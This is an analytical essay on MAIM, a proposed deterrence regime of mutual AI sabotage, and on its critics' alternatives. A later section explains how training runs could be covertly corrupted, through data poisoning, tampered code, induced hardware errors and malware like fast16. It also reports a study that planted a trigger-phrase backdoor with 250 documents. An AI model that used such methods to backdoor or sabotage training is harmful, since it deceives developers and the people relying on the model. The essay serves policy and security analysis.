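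### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it needs weapons that will survive the attack, though it hopes never to use them. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act before its rival finishes an AI project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a closer parallel than the Cold War.

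| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What it deters | A nuclear attack | A bid for dominance through AI |
| When the threat is carried out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the threatening state needs | Weapons that survive a first strike | Access to the rival's project and a way to disrupt it |
| What the target stands to lose | Its cities and armed forces | Its AI project, and possibly much more if the conflict escalates |

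MAIM works mainly through deterrence by denial. A developer that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to start them, whoever sabotages them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or attribution, two of the points on which Wildeford had criticised it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

The answer on retaliation is convincing, although Hendrycks had encouraged the confusion by writing with Schmidt in TIME that destabilising AI projects must "provoke retaliation". In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold also recognises that MAIM does not rest on retaliatory strikes. His criticism concerns how well states can observe each other's progress.

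A state can make a project fail without being identified, but it can't bargain anonymously. A victim that doesn't know who attacked it cannot tell whose demands to meet, and might retaliate against the wrong country. The attacker could privately admit responsibility, but then it would lose the protection of anonymity. The argument that attribution is unnecessary therefore fits covert sabotage, but using the ladder to communicate calls for open attacks.

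Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. They note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive, and that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. The law also relies on imprecise words such as "reasonable". They think governments could start with a loosely defined red line and clarify it in continuing talks.

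The grid is an imperfect comparison because ambiguity works better for deterring an act that a state has to decide to commit than one it may drift into. A foreign government knows whether it is attacking a power grid and can refrain. A country's AI companies may move towards recursion gradually, for commercial reasons, and its government may not realise that a rival thinks they have gone too far.

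### Whether a determined rival would stop

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise a more basic problem with threatening sabotage. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or continues and has it sabotaged by a rival, so it might as well continue.

Some invented numbers show what this objection depends on. Compared with holding back, suppose that a successful recursion would gain a state *V*, that sabotage would cost it *C*, and that the chance of successful sabotage is *p*. The state does better by going ahead if:

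(1 − *p*) × *V* > *p* × *C*

With *V* at 100 and *C* at 25, the threat deters only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 80%. If the state would lose 100 from sabotage, a chance above 50% is enough. Rehman and colleagues describe a case where the state would lose nothing beyond what it would give up anyway, so *C* is zero and it should go ahead unless sabotage is certain to succeed. A larger prize also makes deterrence harder. With *V* at 1,000 and *C* at 100, the chance must be above about 91%.

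The narrow red line is a good answer to this. A state that avoids recursion keeps its clusters, customers and ordinary research, and it could lose some or all of these in an attack, so *C* is well above zero. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat could steer a rival towards less risky methods even if it went on racing, and that the rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving it less for research.

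But the threat also has to apply to both sides. If China holds back and the United States starts a recursion anyway, China is worse off than if it had tried, which gives it a reason to go ahead. Each government has to believe that the other will match its restraint, or that it could stop the other. A country with good defences and excellent hackers might be tempted to demand restraint only from others.

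Threats of sabotage face a further difficulty if the recursion has already begun, because they must then persuade a state to stop something rather than not to start it. Strategists call this compellence, as distinct from deterrence, and usually consider it harder because the state has to back down visibly. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for recursion, so a late threat would have to stop work those companies had already paid for.

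### Who is coercing whom

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND commentary also describes threatening to sabotage a rival's AI development as "unilateral and coercive". They answer that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and its rivals are only trying to preserve a balance of power. They add that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war.

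A threat of sabotage is coercive even when the state making it is defending itself. It is harder to judge whether the project is really a bid for dominance, and under MAIM the frightened rival decides that for itself. If it is wrong, it will have attacked a private company that was building a commercial product. This is also why the word "preemption" is contentious. Strategists usually reserve it for striking an enemy that is about to attack, and would call this kind of sabotage preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja can call it preemptive only by treating the imminent completion of a superintelligence as an imminent attack.

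They concede that few people see it that way yet, but they expect attitudes to change as national security officials grasp the implications of superintelligence. They note that MAD would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may be right that attitudes will change, but a state that acted before then would look like the aggressor to most of the world.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing to superintelligence. Poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could cause a panicked attack whether or not anyone had announced a threat. This is a fair point against critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but it doesn't show that MAIM is safer than other ways of calming the race. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour one alternative, making AI computing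 more resilient.

### How the idea has fared in Washington

Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he had discussed the paper in Washington the previous week, including in the Eisenhower building, where much of the White House staff works. He said that national security officials interested in AI had received it well, while others dismissed AI as hype. He had an interest in describing the response favourably, and a good reception does not show that policy will change. The advocacy arm of his organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, has since urged policymakers to implement the strategy.

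Researchers close to government disagree about the idea. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects MAIM as neither credible nor stabilising and proposes mutual restraint instead. Jacob Stokes, who worked in the Obama administration, is more willing to consider force in *Superpowers and AGI*, his August 2026 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

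The press concentrated on bombing. Wilkins (2026) has a dramatic headline, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, but the summary refers to American preparations and drills. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, on the French site Developpez.com, reported that Stokes wanted Washington to plan for extreme measures, including preventive cyberattacks and conventional strikes on Chinese data centres. It also quoted his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

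Planning for an attack differs from both recommending one and adopting MAIM. A government can prepare such plans in secret, but MAIM requires it to tell its rival what would provoke an attack and to leave its own data centres open to the same threat. Washington may find this second requirement much harder to accept than the idea of attacking China's data centres.

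## The case for protection, restraint or earlier limits

MAIM's critics mostly share its starting assumption that fear could lead a government to attack a rival's AI computing, but they disagree with MAIM and with one another about what to do. Some want states to promise not to interfere with each other's AI programmes, while making their own harder to disrupt. Others want to protect American AI by threatening to punish anyone who steals or sabotages it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to act much earlier by controlling chips and large clusters.

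### RAND's objections to threatening sabotage

Rehman and colleagues published their critique of MAIM in March 2025, the same month as the MAIM paper. They argued that a state has little to lose by defying the threat, and they doubted that anyone could carry it out. Mazarr, a co-author, repeated that doubt in a February 2026 essay, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This objection applies more to bombing than to hacking, because an attacker who wanted to stop one training run would need to reach only the cluster running it, though the attacker would first have to know which cluster that was.

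The critique also argues that the threat of attack would be weakest against the fastest project, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could presumably block the attack. A rival that understood this would want to strike early, when it had the least evidence that it needed to. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side, with no obvious threshold to watch for, would scrutinise the other's AI work with near paranoia.

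Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. This reply is most effective against critics who have no better option to suggest, but two of the three RAND authors proposed alternatives in 2026.

### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr thinks MAIM responds to an unlikely danger, a sudden leap to superintelligence that leaves one state in command. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and to arrive in some fields well before others. Fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are so complicated and subject to chance that greater intelligence won't translate directly into better results. Even where it does, people will need years to validate discoveries and manufacture products. He also expects researchers to need approaches beyond today's language models, which would make progress more uneven still. If he is right,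 no state will suddenly gain the power to impose its will on the others, so at no point would the others need to attack in desperation.

The record so far fits this view, since the United States has not pulled far ahead of China. But it also fits MAIM, under which the sudden change is expected only with a full intelligence recursion. Mazarr also concedes that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. A government that wrongly believed a decisive moment was near might still attack.

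The dangers he does expect are separate and cumulative, such as terrorists using AI to design a pathogen, or a model causing harm that nobody intended. Bombing or hacking another great power's data centres would do little about most of these. His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements:

- **Restraint and reassurance:** The United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States also avoids using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone.
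- **Intelligence and awareness:** The United States learns as much as it can about AI programmes in China and elsewhere, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
- **Continued investment:** It keeps developing and applying AI, so that it never falls far enough behind to consider desperate measures itself.
- **Resilience:** It hides, disperses, hardens and duplicates parts of its AI infrastructure, and prepares society as a whole to keep working through disruption.

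Mazarr emphasizes resilience most. He argues that peace held in the Cold War because each superpower could retaliate even after a first strike, which made striking first pointless. In his view, MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes the normal way to enforce the rules.

Some of these elements conflict. The United States would try to see everything in China's AI programme while concealing parts of its own, and if China did the same, both would know less. Spying also undermines the pledge, because hackers who enter a Chinese laboratory's network to watch its progress may be able to damage its work as well, and China would have only Washington's word that they wouldn't.

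### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's strategy, AGI Rideout, depends less on trust. It calls for the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering whatever military capabilities a rival gains from AI, neither of which requires China's agreement. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the race to AGI, however the race goes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

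Countermeasures would make coming second in the race to AGI less frightening. If the United States could expect to withstand a China that had AGI, it would have less reason to sabotage Chinese clusters, and China could reason the same way. A July 2026 RAND analysis gives this some indirect support. It deals with AI incidents rather than sabotage, but it suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could help a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later.

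Hendrycks and Khoja expect an AI race to cause panic if secrecy and strong defences stop rivals from seeing what is happening or interrupting it. They think a country that followed the Rideout strategy might be most exposed while it was still building its defences.

### How a promise could become believable

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. In their example, an American promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. They have in mind a US commitment never to use AI to threaten another country's survival, which is different from a pledge to leave rivals' AI projects alone. Such a commitment would address the fear that leads to sabotage.

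They analyse such promises with a simple game. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States signals restraint, and the rival decides whether to launch a preventive attack. If the rival holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it.

Suppose an aggressive United States would value that exploitation at 100. Only a penalty of at least 100 would then stop it from breaking its promise. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large, particularly if the United States no longer needs other countries' cooperation. Paying a large sum in advance wouldn't prove good intentions, because an aggressive state would pay it too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one by avoiding an attack until it is strong enough.

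The rival may also worry that a restrained government will turn aggressive later. Let *p* be the probability of this, *L* the rival's loss from subjugation and *c* its loss from a preventive war. In the game, the rival refrains from war only if:

*p* × *L* ≤ *c*

With *L* at 100 and *c* at 20, the rival would tolerate a *p* of up to 20% before going to war. Suppose a cyber operation would remove only a tenth of the danger, but with an expected loss to the rival of just 1, compared with 20 for war. Hacking would then be worthwhile if 0.1 × *p* × 100 were greater than 1, which means *p* above 10%. At 15%, the American promise would be good enough to prevent a war but not to stop the rival from hacking the data centres.

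Patell and Guest suggest combining many measures that would each be too weak alone. Regular diplomacy could show that American intentions haven't changed, although assurances are easy to give whether or not they are sincere. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and tighten the rules on covert action, which let a president limit notice in some cases to a small group of congressional leaders. Tighter rules would be relevant to sabotage, which a government might well want to keep secret.

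Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would give up some American control over computing. In one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This is close to the vulnerability that MAIM relies on, except that the United States would have chosen it. Another idea is a switch that automatically cuts power to important military data centres after an American first strike. An enemy that could fake evidence of a strike could use the switch for sabotage. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

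The best argument for MAIM is that an American promise of restraint would be hard to verify. A rival would need to know that the American models it had heard of could not, or would not, help to subjugate it, and that there were no secret ones. Ruling out secret models might require tracking large amounts of computing throughout the United States. Patell and Guest recognise this difficulty, but a promise doesn't have to be fully verifiable. A rival that already doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only a little reassurance, and only until it catches up.

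### Punishing anyone who attacks

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society to decide what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage ranked first for importance but wasn't among the ten most cost-effective.

Under this proposal, the US government would decide in advance how to respond if a foreign state stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. It would guide its agencies with a detailed, largely classified policy and publish a shorter statement warning adversaries of consequences, such as sanctions, without specifying the exact response to each act. No office is currently responsible for writing such a policy. Private companies own most frontier AI, and the government has never said what it would do if someone attacked them, so a foreign state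 might reasonably conclude that the risk of an attack was acceptable.

Unlike a pledge of restraint, this places no limits on the United States. Washington could threaten to punish anyone who sabotaged American clusters while preparing to sabotage Chinese ones, which Mazarr's pledge would forbid. The United States could also adopt both policies, promising to leave China's AI alone and warning that it would retaliate if China attacked first.

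Gekker and colleagues say that the US government can generally identify who carried out a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to produce convincing public proof. With better attribution, a milder penalty would be enough to deter an attack, but only up to a point. A government that feared for its survival might value a successful attack at 100 units, so even with a 50% chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed 200 units to deter it. Sanctions are unlikely to hurt that much. A declared penalty therefore looks more useful against theft and opportunistic sabotage than against the desperate attacks that MAIM predicts.

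Gekker and colleagues warn that publicly designating AI assets as strategic could backfire by drawing attention to their value and vulnerability. They want penalties severe enough to matter to attackers but proportionate enough to avoid escalation, and they would count even a partial reduction in attacks as a success.

### Why Wildeford doubts that sabotage would deter

Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of nuclear deterrence to seven features. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and the victim knows who launched it. The victim will still be able to retaliate, and its missiles will almost certainly get through. The weapons don't launch themselves, and both sides know all this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM clearly lacks an unmistakable trigger, visibility, attribution and shared understanding. They are unsure whether it has the other three features.

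Hendrycks and Khoja deny that MAIM needs retaliation or attribution, and they add that MAD worked even though its assumptions did not fully hold. These replies do not rebut another of Wildeford and Delaney's arguments, that the victim can deter the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk that the United States will dominate them one day to the risk of nuclear war now. If Washington expects them to have that preference, it can ignore their threats of sabotage.

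However, a nuclear response to a spoiled training run is hard to believe. The argument is stronger against missile strikes and very destructive cyberattacks than against the covert sabotage near the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder. Wildeford and Delaney also expect defiance because opponents of a deal with China could portray it as giving in to blackmail.

Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States commits to massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its AI projects and conceals their progress. The retaliation would go well beyond the proportionate penalties that Gekker and colleagues have in mind. Wildeford and Delaney call the policy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without strong coordination, and note that it would preserve the option of a decisive American victory. Other states fear that outcome, so the policy could give them more reason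 to attack even as it made attacks harder.

A commenter who defended MAIM under the article argued instead that states should keep their AI projects vulnerable, if necessary by agreeing to concentrate their computing. The commenter also argued that stealing a rival's model could serve the same purpose as sabotage, because it narrows the lead that makes the rival dangerous. If so, a policy that stopped theft might leave a frightened state with only more destructive options.

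### Limits on chips and large clusters

MIRI accepts that threats may be necessary but would attach them to something easier to see. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on earlier work by Mazarr among others, and applies them to MAIM:

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Not met: AI can take over research gradually, with no step that clearly crosses the line |
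| Rivals can monitor the red line | Not met: even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do |
| The threatening state can communicate the line clearly | Not met: the MAIM paper never defines it precisely |
| The threatening state is believably able to act | Doubtful: sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| It is believably willing to act | Uncertain: open attacks are risky, though gradual escalation might show resolve |
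| The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain | Probably not met: a delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain: leaders may avoid risks, or fear may make them reckless |

MIRI considers the red line MAIM's main weakness. If states wait until AI systems can run research without people, they have almost no time to react, and a state might need very little time to turn those systems into a decisive weapon. MIRI also considers MAIM's argument circular. A state is supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it may not know when to carry out the threat.

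If sabotaging an AI project isn't enough to deter a rival, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI, but this would replace deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment and make escalation more dangerous. A MIRI essay offers some evidence from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides continued AI development more slowly. The essay's author had not seen even physical strikes halt AI development in an exercise, but calls this a limited sample.

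MIRI would therefore move the red line earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. A foreign government can count factories and large clusters without judging how capable a model is. Stopping a developer is also more feasible at this stage, because it can restart a damaged training run from a checkpoint but can't train a frontier model without enough chips. However, the earlier limit would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

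Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a current version of this plan from MIRI. States would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing and move all but small clusters into monitored data centres. They would track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limits easier to evade, and verify one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models. Barnett concentrates on training because it may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to produce a frontier model but only a few to run one. Once a dangerous model existed, its owner would find it very hard to prove it had deleted every copy.

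Setting the limit earlier doesn't entirely remove the problem of persuading states to stop something they have already begun, because many large and expensive clusters already exist. The plan would let their owners continue to run models, which should make it easier to accept than a demand to shut the clusters down. But Barnett recognises that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, and rivals could suspect that secret training was happening there.

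The limits would also become harder to enforce over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of three to 60 each year. If a training run needed 100,000 chips today, an equally capable model would need about 11,000 after two years at the lower rate and about 28 at the higher rate. A run that small would be very difficult to find. The higher figure may well be too high, but even at the lower one, governments would have to keep tightening the limits or restrict research, as Barnett proposes.

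Hendrycks and Khoja reply that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless someone can detect and stop violations, and they expect MAIM to provide the means for both. MIRI has little ground to object to enforcement. Its essay begins with a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and Barnett lists weak enforcement among the ways governments could lose control. The two sides disagree largely about whether threats of sabotage should come before an agreement or be used to uphold one.

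Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as high if states threaten to sabotage each other's AI development and low under an internationally coordinated halt. These ratings are their own judgements, and the comparison assumes that states agree to the halt, which Barnett and Scher admit would be difficult. They also point out that mutual sabotage requires security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to monitor and disrupt development.

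Earlier limits are harder to combine with Mazarr's approach than with MAIM. Inspectors need chips to be concentrated and visible, but Mazarr would hide and disperse parts of the AI infrastructure to protect them from attack. A government that followed his advice could make a later treaty much harder to verify.

### The factual questions that divide them

- **Will AI power arrive suddenly or gradually?** Mazarr's pledge makes most sense if no state can gain a decisive lead quickly. MAIM's authors think an intelligence recursion could produce one.
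- **How much delay can sabotage cause?** MAIM needs attacks that can keep a project from succeeding. MIRI expects them only to slow it down.
- **What can a rival see from outside?** MAIM requires states to recognise a change in how a laboratory does research, while MIRI's plan requires them to find chips and large clusters.
- **Can a victim identify its attacker?** Declared punishment depends on this more than any of the other proposals.
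- **Can companies protect their clusters from a determined state, and how would rivals react?** Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller expect resilience to calm the competition, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect heavy hardening to cause panic.
- **Would a frightened government believe a promise or an inspection?** If it would believe neither, both restraint and agreed limits would have trouble preventing an attack.

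## Can a training run be corrupted without its owner noticing?

An integrity attack on a training run works best if the owner blames the disappointing model on bad luck or bad engineering. Hendrycks and colleagues think this could work. Training never goes exactly the same way twice, and its outcome is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so sabotage could pass for an ordinary failure. MIRI replies that developers track a model's performance closely during the first stage of training, so they would probably notice interference long before the end. They could then return to the last good checkpoint and lose only some progress.

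Both could be right, because an owner can notice that a model is performing poorly without discovering why. MIRI's argument is mostly about noticing the poor performance. A saboteur who wants to cause delay can accept the owner noticing it, as long as the owner doesn't find the cause.

### What tampering would look like

Developers most closely watch the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. It falls fast at first and then slowly, with occasional spikes. Developers also forecast the loss from smaller runs and test the model during training.

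Someone who can alter the training data could add material that teaches the model falsehoods, or remove material it needs. Nothing would crash, and the loss might look normal, because a model can learn to predict bad text as well as good. The company could detect the change through weak test results in the affected subjects, or through files that don't match its record of what it collected. But developers gather so much text that some of it is bad even without tampering, so finding bad text wouldn't by itself reveal an attack.

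Changes to the training software could make the model learn more slowly or learn the wrong things. The altered program would remain as evidence, and progress might drop below the forecast starting on the day of the change. In reinforcement learning, a skewed grader would reward the wrong behaviour, so the model's scores would rise but its results on independent tests would not.

Hardware can miscalculate, but one bad chip usually has less influence than its owner might fear. Suppose a cluster trains 1,000 copies of the model at once, and a fault makes the gradient from one copy 10% too large. The average gradient then moves by only:

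10% ÷ 1,000 = 0.01%

A much larger error would move the average more, but would probably show up as a spike. A saboteur who controlled only a few chips would therefore have to choose between having little effect and risking discovery, although small errors in the same direction could add up over hundreds of thousands of steps. Tampering with software that every chip runs would keep the error from being diluted in the average. Comparing the chips with each other wouldn't reveal the tampering either, because they would all be wrong in the same way.

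Chips can also run slowly while calculating correctly. *GUARD*, which describes a system for finding slow machines, explains that standard health checks mainly test whether hardware works correctly and often miss slowdowns. In a run lasting months, even small slowdowns waste a lot of computing.

A bribed or threatened employee could use any of these routes without breaking in, because changing data and code is part of the job. The sabotage would appear in the records of who changed what, but it might look like an ordinary mistake.

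### How often runs go wrong by themselves

Large training runs break down often. Meta reported a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours while training Llama 3, its 2024 model, on some 16,000 chips, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The same paper reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Most of those jobs must have been far smaller than a frontier run.

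In about 72% of the incidents, an error message or similar signal pointed to the problem. Another 11% were harder to diagnose because the job hung, slowed down or produced invalid numbers for no obvious reason. The remaining 17% were deliberate stops by engineers who wanted to change the code or data. One job on about 1,000 chips started 28 times in ten days.

The same symptom can also have different causes. Wan and colleagues counted 92 cases of three common symptoms over a month in jobs using more than 2,000 chips, and traced 45 to hardware or other infrastructure and 47 to code. An engineer who sees one of these symptoms has no particular reason to suspect a foreign intelligence service.

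Sabotage therefore has plenty of cover, but randomness provides less of it than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. After changing the code, ByteDance's engineers may rerun the last few steps to check that the loss matches the earlier curve exactly. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated short, fault-free runs of two small models and found that the final loss varied by less than 0.0005.

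A frontier developer has no second, clean copy of the whole training run to compare with the one it has. Repeating a few steps won't reveal tampering with data or software that the original and the repeat share, because the results will match and both will be wrong.

### Errors that leave no message

A chip sometimes returns a wrong answer without reporting an error, a failure engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large runs to hardware defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

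Silent errors caused six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). These were 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Google similarly estimated one silent error every week or two for its Gemini model. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 20,000 chips would have such an interruption about once a week, and one of 100,000 chips about every day and a half, though newer chips may have a higher or lower rate.

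These counts exclude any undetected errors, and such errors are hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study by ByteDance engineers, covers 23 defective chips from a large production cluster. The usual tests missed more than 60% of defective chips, partly because a chip may fail only on particular data. In an earlier case, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of testing to identify the faulty machines.

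Detection is improving. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for silent errors during training. The system is meant to improve on existing methods, which either used too much computing or were not accurate enough. The paper draws on 35 million chip-hours of experience, equivalent to running 20,000 chips for 73 days.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that some silent errors are harmless noise, while others cause spikes or permanently push the model off course. In experiments on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters (weights), they limited the damage by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing those steps.

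Xia and colleagues report more worrying findings. They injected errors into 1% of the training steps of two small models and compared the loss with that of clean runs. Some errors caused a large jump in loss that faded as training went on. Others barely changed the loss when they occurred but left the largest difference at the end of training. A developer watching only for spikes would therefore miss the more harmful errors.

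The larger of these two models had 135 million parameters, about 3,000 times fewer than the largest Llama 3, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Hardware faults also occur at random, whereas a saboteur could choose errors that are hard to see. But Meta and Google both finished their models despite regular silent errors. Training evidently tolerates a fair amount of corruption, so a saboteur would have to cause considerably worse errors than a few faulty chips do.

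### Planting a behaviour with a few documents

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on poisoned training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

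In this experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, but 100 did not work reliably. The largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data, about 0.00016%. The larger models were no harder to poison, though many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data.

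The result is weak evidence about how easily an attacker could make a model worse in general. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, so clean documents don't counteract what the model learns from the poisoned ones. General ability is much harder to damage. A model learns arithmetic, for example, from a huge number of correct sums, which would outweigh the wrong ones in 250 poisoned documents. To weaken a model generally, an attacker would probably have to alter a substantial share of the data, which the developer would be more likely to notice.

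A planted behaviour is therefore a poor way to slow a rival down while it stays hidden. It might be more useful in a crisis, if the attacker could trigger it in a model that the rival's government relied on. The experiment used a very simple behaviour and models much smaller than today's best ones, so it did not establish whether 250 documents would be enough to plant something more complicated in a frontier model.

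### Fast16

The closest known precedent for secretly corrupting a training run is fast16, malware that introduced small, systematic errors into the calculations of certain engineering programs as they ran. The security company SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) dates the malware's core components to 2005, long before modern AI. An engineer who doubted a result might repeat the calculation on a different computer, so the malware spread to other machines on the same network and corrupted their results too.

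SentinelOne could not establish exactly what the attackers wanted to disrupt. Symantec's follow-up analysis, *Fast16*, found that they were targeting simulations of nuclear detonations. The malware interfered only when a full-scale simulation reached conditions found inside an exploding nuclear weapon. In one version, it gradually reduced the reported pressure towards 1% of its true value as the simulated uranium became denser. If the reduction was linear, the reported pressure would have been about 10% too low a tenth of the way through that increase in density.

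Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the target was probably Iran and that the United States, Israel or another ally probably created the malware. The malware would have made designs that might have worked look like failures to engineers.

It isn't known whether the victims ever found fast16. More than 20 years passed before the public learned what it did. Someone uploaded a copy in 2017 to a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, and when SentinelOne published its report, almost none of those programs flagged it.

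The damage is also uncertain. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, told Zero Day that fast16 would have wasted time and resources and lowered morale. He thinks an error of 1% to 5% would probably not have looked odd on a graph. Symantec found a hint that users did notice something, because the attackers seem to have added support for an older version of the software after adding support for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed the newer version and gone back to the older one, and the attackers may then have followed them.

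If so, the engineers saw that their results were bad and tried a sensible remedy but missed the real cause. This supports the MAIM proposal on the point that matters most to a saboteur. It also exposes a weakness in MIRI's answer, since returning to a clean checkpoint does little good if whatever corrupted the run is still there.

But fast16's creators had some advantages that an attacker on a modern AI company would lack. They had to handle up to ten versions of commercial software over several years, while an AI company may change its training code several times in a week. Each change could stop tailored malware from working or cause it to trigger a crash that reveals it. Iran's engineers also relied heavily on simulations because they were not carrying out physical tests, whereas an AI developer can test the model itself at any checkpoint. People also still mostly trusted their computers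 in 2005, a Symantec researcher told Zero Day.

### Stuxnet

The United States and Israel created Stuxnet, which put Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz under destructive strain while showing their operators normal readings. According to Zero Day, a Dutch agent installed it in autumn 2007 and it went undetected for three years. It was discovered after it spread beyond Natanz by mistake and crashed other computers.

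Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) reported in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, and they thought Stuxnet could be responsible. These centrifuges often broke anyway, which must have made the sabotage harder to recognise, but the losses were greater than expected.

Stuxnet probably destroyed around 11% of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. A later report by the same three researchers, covered by Dawn, concluded that the attack delayed the plant's expansion but did not stop Iran from stockpiling enriched uranium. Estimates of the delay vary widely. Some Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*, while other assessments emphasise how quickly the plant recovered.

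MIRI cites the 11% as evidence that malware would reach only some of a rival's AI hardware before the owner stopped it. That inference is reasonable for attacks that physically destroy chips, but it is less relevant to corrupting a training run, because a flaw in shared software can affect the whole model.

Stuxnet also did harm after its discovery. Albright said that "if nothing else, it hit their confidence", according to CBS News. Iranian engineers now had reason to suspect sabotage whenever equipment failed, and Zero Day reports that this continued to undermine the nuclear programme.

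### The ByteDance intern

Only one of these cases involved AI training, and it was apparently the work of an insider with no known link to a foreign state. ByteDance said in October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training that summer (TechNode, 2024). The company had dismissed the intern in August, according to Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

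ByteDance said in a statement quoted by Futurism that the interference affected a research project by its commercial technology team, but not its large models or the services it offered the public. The company said online claims that the incident had involved more than 8,000 chips and cost millions of dollars were exaggerated. It nevertheless sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

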